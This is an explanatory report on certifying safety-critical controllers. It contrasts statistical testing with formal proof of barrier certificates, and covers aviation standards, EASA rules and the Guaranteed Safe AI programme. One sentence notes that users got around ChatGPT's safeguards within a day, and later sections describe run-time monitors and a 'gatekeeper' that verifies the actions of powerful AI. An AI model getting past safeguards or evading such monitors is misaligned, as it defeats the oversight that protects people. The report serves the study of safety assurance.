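Aviation and industrial standards set numerical limits on failures but apply them mainly to hardware. For software, regulators look at how developers specified, wrote and checked it. Aviation has had rules for using formal proof since 2011. Statistical testing has a smaller role because the rate aviation allows for its worst failures is too low to confirm by testing real aircraft.

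### Numerical targets and what they leave out

On a large passenger aircraft, a failure that would normally kill most of the people on board must be "extremely improbable". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interpret this as an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Their guidance derives the figure from past accidents. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. For new designs to do no worse, all systems together must cause no more than one serious accident per 10 million hours. The guidance then assumes that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gives each an equal share of that limit.

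Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that the target is reasonable. If the target is met, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly for 30 years has about a 10 percent chance of ever suffering a given failure. They also note that the target excludes software faults.

The exclusion reflects a difference in how hardware and software fail. Hardware parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure and combine. If two independent units each fail with probability 10⁻⁵ in an hour, both fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻¹⁰. A software fault is instead present from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it, so two copies of a program fail together when they receive the same input.

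DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets objectives for the development process, none of which is a failure rate. The most critical software has 71 objectives, including tracing every requirement to the code and measuring how thoroughly the tests exercise it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods did not give trustworthy results.

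IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, makes a similar division. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with one band of permitted failure rates for systems that operate continuously and another for systems that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown. The last two columns of the table give the amount of testing needed, by the zero-failure formula, to show at β = 10⁻⁹ that a system is below the upper limit of its band.

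| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free hours needed | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 2.1 million | 197 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 21 million | 2,062 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 210 million | 20,700 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 billion | 207,000 |

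Engineers calculate whether random hardware failures stay within the band. For software, the SIL determines which development and testing techniques the standard recommends. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4. But another part of the standard states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

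Following the techniques that IEC 61508 recommends does not establish that software meets the numerical target in the standard's table. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) call it "astonishing" that users of the standard still disagree about what compliance proves. A development method's past success is also limited evidence. In the 1993 paper that the 2011 one revisits, they calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still about 8 percent.

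### Testing for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹

Suppose an engineer wants to show by testing alone that a one-hour flight ends in a catastrophic failure with probability at most ε = 10⁻⁹. With no failures and β = 10⁻⁹, the number of independent flights required is

N = ln(1/β)/ε = 20.7/10⁻⁹ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁰

A single aircraft would have to fly for about 2.4 million years. Lowering the required confidence to 95 percent still leaves 3 billion flights. Longer flights do not reduce the total flying time, because a ten-hour flight is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ and so a tenth as many flights are needed.

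Butler and Finelli make the same argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours. Software that exactly meets this requirement fails on average once every 10¹⁰ hours, so seeing one failure would take 114 years even with 10,000 copies running at once.

They then consider two ways to reduce the testing needed. The first is to extrapolate from the faults already fixed. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six successive versions. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

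Littlewood and Strigini explain that such progress slows down because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

The other way is redundancy, such as having three separately written programs vote on each output. Suppose each program fails once in a million executions. If their failures are independent, at least two fail on the same execution with probability 3 × 10⁻¹², or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one execution per second. If they always fail on the same inputs, the hourly probability is about 0.4 percent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would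 predict. Proving that joint failures are rare enough requires as much testing as before. The same problem would arise with three separately trained neural controllers, particularly if they learned from the same simulator.

Prior knowledge can reduce the testing required, but only if it is already strong. In Littlewood and Strigini's Bayesian analysis, someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. Giving it an even chance of surviving a billion hours would therefore require observing a billion failure-free hours first.

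### What a fast simulator changes

Simulating 20 billion one-hour flights is feasible. If each processor core simulates flight 1,000 times faster than real time, 10,000 cores could finish in about 12 weeks. Testing a certificate at 20 billion individual states is faster, taking less than six hours at a million states per second.

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge in 2011 that cheap computing has made very extensive testing feasible. They argue that the main doubts then concern the test setup and the program that decides whether each result is correct. A certificate makes results easier to judge, because checking a state only requires evaluating the inequalities. It does not remove simulator error, and showing by direct comparison that this error affects at most one flight in a billion would take 20 billion real flights in addition to the simulated ones.

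The simulator also needs to produce rare conditions about as often as they occur in real flights. Suppose two sensors fail together in one real flight in 10 million, but in only one simulated flight in 100 billion. A controller that crashes whenever both sensors fail would crash 100 times as often as the target allows, yet it would have about an 80 percent chance of passing all 20 billion simulated flights.

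Testing is most promising for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their requirement would take about 16 days. A flight control system processes ten or more inputs per second, so testing at that speed saves no time over real operation. It might save time for an emergency shutdown system, although checking the system's response can take longer than a tenth of a second.

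For these systems, the right measure is the probability of failure on demand, which closely resembles an ε for whole trajectories. If each sampled run represents one demand, the thousand safe runs that Rickard and colleagues used for a direct test would support the table's figure for SIL 1 but not for SIL 2. Some real requirements are far stricter. Littlewood and Strigini report a required probability of 10⁻⁷ for the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, and 10⁻⁹ for that of the EPR, a type of reactor later proposed for Britain. Showing by simulation that a system meets these requirements would take about 200 million and 20 billion demands, respectively, at β = 10⁻⁹.

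Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. Standards are unlikely to require this because it is impractical for many other systems, so he warns that engineers who only follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

### Why ε over states is not a failure rate

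An ε of 10⁻⁹ for random states does not meet a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A controller that acts ten times per second passes through 36,000 states in an hour. If the samples follow the same distribution as the states in flight, the probability of at least one violation in that hour is at most 36,000ε, or 3.6 × 10⁻⁵.

Lowering this bound to 10⁻⁹ requires ε = 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ and about 7.5 × 10¹⁴ independent states. At a million states per second, that would take 24 years on one machine. The ε of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ that Kong and colleagues obtained from a million states would be useless here, because multiplying it by 36,000 gives a bound of about 2.

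The bound can be much higher than the actual risk, since a certificate may fail at a state from which the aircraft still flies safely. But if the samples came uniformly from a box of possible states, converting ε into an hourly rate requires knowing how often the aircraft visits each part of the box.

Sampling whole flights avoids this conversion. The result is a probability per flight, and dividing it by the flight's length gives the average rate per hour. The flights must start from realistic conditions and include realistic disturbances throughout.

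### What DO-333 requires of a proof

DO-333, published in 2011 as a supplement to DO-178C, sets out how developers can use formal methods as evidence for airborne software. Applicants have to meet three conditions that apply to any such method:

- Every notation in the analysis must have a precise, mathematically defined meaning.
- The applicant must justify that the method is sound.
- The applicant must state and justify all the assumptions behind the analysis.

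Random testing cannot meet the second condition because it can accept an invalid certificate, however small ε is. A verifier may return "unknown", because completeness is not required. dReal's tolerance is also acceptable in principle, because it can cause false alarms but not false proofs.

Results from fast neural network verifiers are harder to justify to regulators. Several of these tools do not round their bounds outward, so an applicant would have to show that rounding errors cannot produce a false proof. If a tool's results replace other checks, the applicant would also need to qualify the tool, which means giving regulators evidence that it works correctly. Qualification should catch errors like the pooling bug that led α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to "prove" false properties.

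Formal analysis can replace some tests, but developers still have to run the software on its target hardware. In a presentation, the avionics maker Collins Aerospace (2019) said formal methods could eliminate some testing, but not all.

A Lyapunov or barrier certificate also fits awkwardly into DO-333, because the supplement covers whether software meets its requirements, while a certificate describes how the aircraft behaves with that software in control. The certificate would therefore mainly support the safety assessment of the whole system. A proof about the software could then show that the code implements the controller the certificate assumes.

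In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini raised two objections to relying on proofs. A proof may contain an error, in which case it gives no information about the real failure rate. It also applies to a formal description, which may not match the product or its environment. They expected better tools to reduce the first problem but not the second. In 2011 they added that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. The penalties in VNN-COMP now provide a little evidence of this kind for neural network verifiers.

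They also suggest treating a proof as evidence that a system has no faults, while allowing for some probability that the proof is wrong. Suppose that probability is 0.1 percent, and that if the proof is wrong, the system would fail on only one demand in 10,000. The overall probability of failure on demand is then 10⁻⁷. The calculation is easy, but there is little data to support a figure such as 0.1 percent.

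### The rules for learned components in late 2026

EASA has published detailed expectations for machine learning, but its rules are not yet final. Its guidance classifies systems by autonomy. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may act with little or no human intervention. A neural controller that flies an aircraft without pilot intervention would belong to Level 3.

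In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks applicants for Levels 1 and 2 to give quantifiable bounds on how well a trained model generalizes to new data, and to check those bounds on a test set. EASA therefore accepts statistical generalization bounds as part of the evidence, and a scenario bound is one such bound. These bounds do not relax the numerical targets, however. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) states that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. It suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases, where a bound on average performance can be weak.

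The same paper proposes that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This could help developers of neural certificates. A program that trains certificates could be exempt if a sound verifier checks every certificate, though the verifier would then need the scrutiny instead. A random test would probably not count as full verification.

EASA also studied formal methods for machine learning in ForMuLA, a 2023 project with Collins Aerospace. The two organizations examined a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. They used formal methods and statistical techniques to check the network's stability, its robustness and whether it behaved as intended. They concluded that formal methods can help applicants meet several of EASA's objectives, but that the tools need to scale better to high-dimensional models,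 and they deliberately recommended no particular method.

The bearing study is limited evidence for flight control. Ground crews use the network's output to plan maintenance, so the network does not control the aircraft, and a wrong estimate does not change its next inputs.

A separate research project for EASA examined how to obtain guarantees of generalization and robustness. Its test cases included ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. According to the project's report, several areas still need research to find efficient and practicable ways to meet EASA's objectives.

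EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, covers supervised and unsupervised learning but not reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error. A second proposal will apply the general framework to each area of aviation, according to *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (Avionics and Testing Innovations, 2025). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that by September EASA had neither responded to them nor published the second proposal.

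The draft third issue of the concept paper is the first to cover reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. EASA (2026) released the draft in June and accepted comments until 12 August, so the guidance most relevant to neural controllers is the least settled.

Industry is writing its own standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked on it since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) describes the draft as a process standard for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use AI. Like DO-178C, it focuses on how developers work, which leaves much of the choice between proof and statistical evidence to the applicant.

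In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE has scheduled a separate study for June 2027 on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. SAE Update (2024) reports that EASA, the FAA and Brazil's aviation authority backed the committee's results, and that committee members had compared the draft's objectives with those in EASA's concept paper.

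The FAA has been less specific. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles, such as introducing AI gradually and treating networks fixed after training differently from those that keep learning in service. It prescribes neither generalization bounds nor formal proof.

The FAA also sponsors research on more flexible approaches. In a 2026 report for the agency, Paul, Prince and colleagues use "overarching properties" to assess an AI system that helps an aircraft align with a runway. The applicant has to argue that the developers specified the right behaviour, that the system follows the specification, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. The applicant chooses the evidence. A barrier certificate, whether it came from samples or a proof, could help show that the system follows its specification, but the regulator would have to judge whether it was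 strong enough for the risk.

### Systems already in service

Formal proof has supported the approval of conventional software. Airbus used it to replace some unit tests of flight software for the A380. The developers of the automatic train control on line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, proved that the system's safety-critical code met its specification. Collins Aerospace's *Injecting Formal Methods into the Mainstream* (2019) lists formally proved partitioning kernels among the company's practices. These kernels keep programs on a shared computer from interfering with one another.

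Aviation also uses statistical simulation. The developers of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, simulated millions of encounters to compare the risk of collision with and without the system. Comparing these risks is much easier than demonstrating a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, because the system is a last resort for aircraft that are already too close.

No certified or fielded system appears to have relied on a neural Lyapunov or barrier certificate, either sampled or proved. EASA's examples of AI in aviation, as given in Waller's 2025 presentation *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, include spotting other aircraft, inspecting parts, managing traffic and detecting debris on runways, but not stabilizing an aircraft with a neural controller.

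## Arguments over when a probabilistic certificate is enough

Researchers disagree about how much a proof adds once a system has passed extensive random tests. Some doubt that a proof about a model shows much about the physical machine. Others argue that random testing cannot protect a system from someone looking for its weak points. Which side is right depends on the system, especially on who or what can steer it into untested states and what happens after a failure.

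### Guaranteed safe AI and its scale of verifiers

Much of the recent debate began with a position paper on AI safety. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of high-risk AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
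- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world model

Barrier certificates fit this scheme. The closed-loop dynamics are the world model, the unsafe states give the specification, and the verifier checks the certificate.

Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly thorough kinds of testing. At Levels 6 and 7, the verifier would cover every possible input if it ran forever. A Level 8 verifier can stop after a finite time and quantify how much it has left uncovered. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and for a formal proof that bound is zero. Level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. They count only Levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees.

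A certificate that passes a sound verifier reaches Level 9. A sampled certificate is closest to Level 8, because ε bounds the probability of a violation under the sampling distribution. It falls short of Level 9 because that bound is wrong with probability up to β. Scenario bounds therefore seem to fit on the scale, but Dalrymple and colleagues also object to evidence that assumes future inputs will resemble the test inputs, and every scenario bound depends on that assumption.

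### The case for probabilistic evidence

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification is unlikely to provide strong guarantees about the physical world soon. One of his examples, quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, is the Perseverance Mars lander. The proof covered the onboard software but not the landing, which a defective transistor could still have ruined. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks a proof only shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model matches reality, and he would rather analyse the possible threats directly.

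One of the position paper's co-authors replied to these critics that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees may be right even if nobody can predict the temperature itself. Similarly, a proof for the two-state system can allow for error in the friction coefficient. Allowing for a larger error makes the proof more likely to cover the real machine but harder to find, and if the error allowed is large enough, no valid certificate exists.

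Model error also determines how much a proof helps. A proof removes only ε from the bound ε + η for simulated runs, where η is the simulator's error. Suppose η is 0.001 and two million simulated runs have given ε = 0.00001. A proof would lower the bound from 0.00101 to 0.001, so the engineer would do better to improve the model. For a well-measured motor, η may be small enough that ε matters more.

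Another argument is that a quantified risk is better than no result. Kong and colleagues offer their sampled method for systems with too many dimensions to divide into cells. Dalrymple and colleagues also favour numerical evidence, because it lets society set a required level of safety. They suggest that if a self-driving car completes a million miles without intervention, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. "Probably" is weak, since a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37 percent chance of passing the test. At 95 percent confidence, the test supports an upper limit of three failures per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues add that their estimate may stop being valid if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

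Dickson doesn't object to modest numerical claims. He writes that using formal models to roughly estimate failure rates would be "much more reasonable" than promising strong proofs. But the ε in a sampling guarantee applies to randomly drawn states and doesn't measure a failure rate.

Rickard and colleagues argue for learning certificates from sampled runs because some systems are known only through data. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) make the same argument for controllers trained by trial and error. They fit a strict and a lenient barrier certificate to sampled trajectories, generate states that only the lenient one accepts, and train the controller further on those states.

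A sound proof needs a model, so the lack of one is the best reason for accepting samples. But the lack of a model does not make the samples representative. Prashant and Easwaran list differences between training and deployment among the main obstacles to safety, yet they assume that both produce the same distribution of trajectories and call this assumption "trivial". Further training also changes the controller, and therefore the trajectories, so the final version needs fresh samples.

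### The case for insisting on proof

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests are likely to be inadequate against an adversary, who may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

Even an attacker who only guesses can have a good chance of finding a violation that testing missed. Suppose an engineer tests a certificate at N random states, and an attacker then tries N more. At the violation probability that is worst for the engineer, there is a 25 percent chance that the engineer finds nothing and the attacker finds a violation. If the attacker can try ten times as many states as the engineer, this worst-case chance rises to 72 percent. A gradient search would usually need far fewer attempts. The scenario theorem still holds, but it applies to states drawn at random,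 and an attacker who finds one violation can reuse it as often as they like.

A controller can have the same effect without any attacker. For example, a planner might generate 1,000 routes, discard those that the certificate rejects and take the fastest of the rest. If the certificate wrongly approves one route in 100,000, up to 1 percent of decisions will include such a route. The unsafe route may well be the fastest, because it cuts a corner that the safe ones go around. The risk per decision can therefore be 1,000 times the risk for a random route.

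A proof rules out such violations throughout the verified region, but only for the attacks that the model includes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Similarly, if someone falsifies a position sensor's readings, the certificate's inequalities still hold, but the controller responds to the wrong state.

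Proof is also necessary when a certificate serves as a premise in a larger proof. The method for verifying a large system in parts, for example, requires each part's inequality to hold at every state. Sampled certificates can support a weaker conclusion. If each of 100 certificates fails on at most 0.1 percent of runs of the complete system, the share of runs on which any of them fails is at most 10 percent. (The values of β add up in the same way.) Engineers who test each part separately cannot add the figures, because connected parts visit different states from isolated ones. They have to sample the complete system, which loses much of the benefit of dividing it.

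Small risks also accumulate over many runs. At ε = 10⁻⁶ per run, 1,000 machines that each make 100 runs a day could average up to 37 failures a year. A proof has a similar problem if its model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the controller takes ten steps per second, this lower bound is 96.5 percent for an hour and 42 percent for a day.

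The reply to critics suggests proving safety for a short period and shutting the system down unless a new proof is ready before that period ends. This makes each proof easier and gives engineers a chance to correct the model. If they don't, the risk from model error accumulates across periods.

### Conditions for accepting a sampled certificate

Severity, fleet size and the quality of any fallback together determine how many samples an engineer needs. Let K be the number of runs that the whole fleet will make during its service life, and A the expected number of accidents that would be tolerable over that time. Let p be the probability that the fallback fails to prevent an accident after the controller fails. The expected number of accidents is at most Kεp, so ε must be no more than A/(Kp). If a fixed system passes every test, the number of runs required is

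N = ln(1/β) × Kp/A

With no fallback (p = 1), a tolerance of one accident (A = 1) and β = 10⁻⁹, N is about 21 times the number of runs the fleet will make in its lifetime. Even at 95 percent confidence, N is still three times that number. Tests on real machines before launch can't supply that many runs, so the runs would have to come from a simulator. If a fallback fails only once in 1,000 attempts, N at β = 10⁻⁹ drops to about 2 percent of the fleet's lifetime runs.

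The formula assumes that ε describes the runs the fleet will actually make. The table adds the conditions that make this reasonable.

| Condition | A sampled certificate can be enough if | A proof is needed if |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | a failure causes delay or minor damage | a failure can kill people |
| Operating distribution | engineers have recorded it and can detect changes | it is unknown or keeps changing |
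| Adversary | nobody is searching for states where the certificate fails | an attacker or an optimizer can choose the state |
| Horizon and fleet size | the formula gives a practical number of tests | it requires more precision than the simulator has |
| Fallback | a separate device prevents harm after a failure | the controller is the last line of defence |
| Model | engineers have only data, or model error is much larger than ε | the equations are accurate within known limits |

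Some of these conditions matter more than others. A good fallback can make up for a severe failure or a large fleet, but a probabilistic certificate is not enough against an attacker who chooses the state, however small ε is. If there is an attacker and no accurate model, neither sampling nor proof is enough, and the engineer has to restrict what the system can do or add a fallback simple enough to verify.

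The value of a proof also depends on certain conditions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) assesses formal evidence by whether the proof is sound, the tool is qualified and the verified model matches the implemented system.

### A warehouse robot and a collision-avoidance controller

Suppose 100 warehouse robots each make 100 trips a day for ten years, or 36.5 million trips. Each robot has an emergency stop that fails once in 1,000 attempts, and the operator will accept an expected 0.1 collisions over the ten years. The formula gives ε = 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, which requires about 7.6 million successful simulated trips at β = 10⁻⁹. If a trip takes one minute and the simulator runs 1,000 times faster than real time, one processor core could run these simulations in about five days.

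Simulator error could still make the real risk much higher, but the emergency stop also lets the operator collect evidence from real robots without exposing people to every controller failure. The fleet would complete 7.6 million real trips in about two years. The operator would have to test again after changing the layout or the controller.

The stop also has to work in the situations where the controller fails. If both rely on a camera that cannot detect someone crouching behind a pallet, the stop will fail almost every time in that situation, rather than once in 1,000 times. If the stop has a separate sensor and nobody is trying to cause a crash, a sampled certificate for the main controller is reasonable.

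An aircraft collision-avoidance controller is a much worse candidate for a probabilistic certificate. A mistake can kill hundreds of people, and the controller is itself the fallback when other safeguards fail. Suppose it handles 100,000 encounters a year for 30 years, and regulators will accept an expected 0.01 collisions caused by its advice. The required ε is 3.3 × 10⁻⁹, which takes about 6.2 billion sampled encounters to establish.

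A thousand processor cores could simulate that many one-minute encounters in about four days, again at 1,000 times real speed. But the simulator would also have to model pilots' behaviour accurately enough to estimate risks of a few in a billion, and nobody has records that precise. Even without hostile intent, other pilots may turn or climb in ways the simulator rarely produces.

A proof can cover every manoeuvre within given limits. The horizontal geometry of an encounter between two aircraft needs only five state variables (distance, bearing, relative heading and two speeds), and sound verifiers have handled systems of that size. The proof can show that the aircraft stay a certain distance apart if the encounter begins early enough and both stay within the limits. It cannot show that they never collide, because some encounters begin too late for any manoeuvre to help. Engineers can use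 recorded and simulated encounters to estimate how often encounters begin too late or aircraft exceed the limits.

### Combining samples with proof

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to test each candidate certificate at random states and send only those that pass to a sound verifier. The resulting proof is as strong as any other, so sampling only saves time, and it may not save much. In the Hyperlyve comparison, verifiers rejected a badly flawed robot-arm candidate within seconds. The candidate that took α,β-CROWN almost an hour failed in only one region, which random samples could easily miss.

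Samples are more useful when a verifier runs out of time. Suppose it has proved the inequalities everywhere except in some undecided boxes, which have total probability u. If random tests inside those boxes bound the probability of a violation there by ε′ with confidence 1 − β, then, with the same confidence, a random state violates the certificate with probability at most uε′.

In the camera-based braking system, 2,752 of 10,000 cells were still undecided. If all the settled cells were safe and every cell were equally likely, 20,700 successful tests in the undecided cells would give an overall bound of 0.00028. Sampling the whole domain would take about 75,000 tests to reach the same bound. If only 1 percent of the domain were undecided, sampling that part would take one hundredth as many tests as sampling the whole domain.

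Engineers can also prove a critical part with few state variables and sample the rest, much as chip designers prove small blocks and simulate the whole chip. The warehouse robot's emergency stop needs only two variables, its speed v and its distance s from an obstacle. If the brakes slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second, a suitable barrier certificate is

B = v²/4 − s

While the robot brakes, v²/4 falls at the rate v. If the obstacle is stationary, s falls at the same rate, so B stays constant. If B is at or below zero when braking starts, s cannot be negative when the robot stops. At 2 metres per second, the robot needs 1 metre to stop, plus 0.2 metres if the brakes take a tenth of a second to respond. With the same delay and a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second, it needs a gap of about 3 metres.

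The combined claim has two parts. First, if the brakes work as modelled, the robot never drives into an obstacle that the sensor detects in time, whatever the main controller does. Second, with confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of trips need the emergency stop.

A run-time monitor applies the same idea to more complicated systems. In the "black-box simplex" design described in the reply to critics, an advanced controller runs the system, with a simpler one as backup. Before each step, the monitor checks whether the simple controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If not, the simple controller takes over. The monitor only has to predict a step or two ahead, and nobody has to verify the advanced controller. The system is safe from every state in the simple controller's proved region, as long as the monitor's predictions are sound and its measurements are accurate. Random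 tests can estimate how often the simple controller takes over, which affects performance but not safety.

An engineer can use the same arrangement to keep the system out of boxes that a verifier left undecided. The engineer must also prove that, once the monitor acts, the simple controller can turn the system away before it enters one of these boxes. Dalrymple and colleagues include a backup of this kind in their proposal for self-driving cars.

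Monitors can also detect errors in the model. The reply to critics gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, whose simulator represents the soft rubber on the bat with three extra springs. Nobody has proved a bound on this approximation's error, but a monitor could detect when the ball behaves differently from the simulation and switch to a backup controller. The system will already have deviated from the model by then, so the proof for the backup needs enough margin to cover the delay.

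### Where the guaranteed safe AI programme stands

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that verification tools cannot handle networks with billions of parameters, and the evidence from control systems supports him. The largest certificate that Vertovec and colleagues verified has about 66,000 weights and covers a system with few state variables. However, the position paper doesn't require anyone to verify the weights of a large model. A verifier or monitor can check the model's outputs instead, as in the simplex design.

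Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple first directed. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. In November 2025, it dropped its plan to fund a specialised AI team because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary skills, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

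Nora Ammann has since become the programme's director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, she writes that £18 million has moved from training AI models to building verification tools. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers "less likely" than before. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027.

Ammann's plan still includes certificates, for systems in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller are certified together. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a project led by Abate on certifying AI agents and active work on supermartingale certificates, which Kong and colleagues use for noisy systems.

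Ammann describes neural certificates as far easier to check than to find. The Hyperlyve results give this some support, since the final check took about 4 percent of the total time for both the ten-state epidemic model and the robot arm. But the remaining time included checks of earlier candidates, and other verifiers timed out on the finished robot-arm certificate.

Some supporters have become wary of the word "guarantee". The newsletter *Progress in GSAI* changed its name to *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* in late 2025, partly because "guarantee" does not suggest several imperfect layers of protection. Its author still likes the position paper but sees more value in easier, less controversial work on AI security.

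AI has made software proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs could establish that a controller's code or a verifier works correctly, but they do not reduce the number of boxes that branch and bound needs for a neural controller. AI might help more by finding proofs that need no boxes, such as the short list of inequalities that settles the epidemic model in any number of dimensions.
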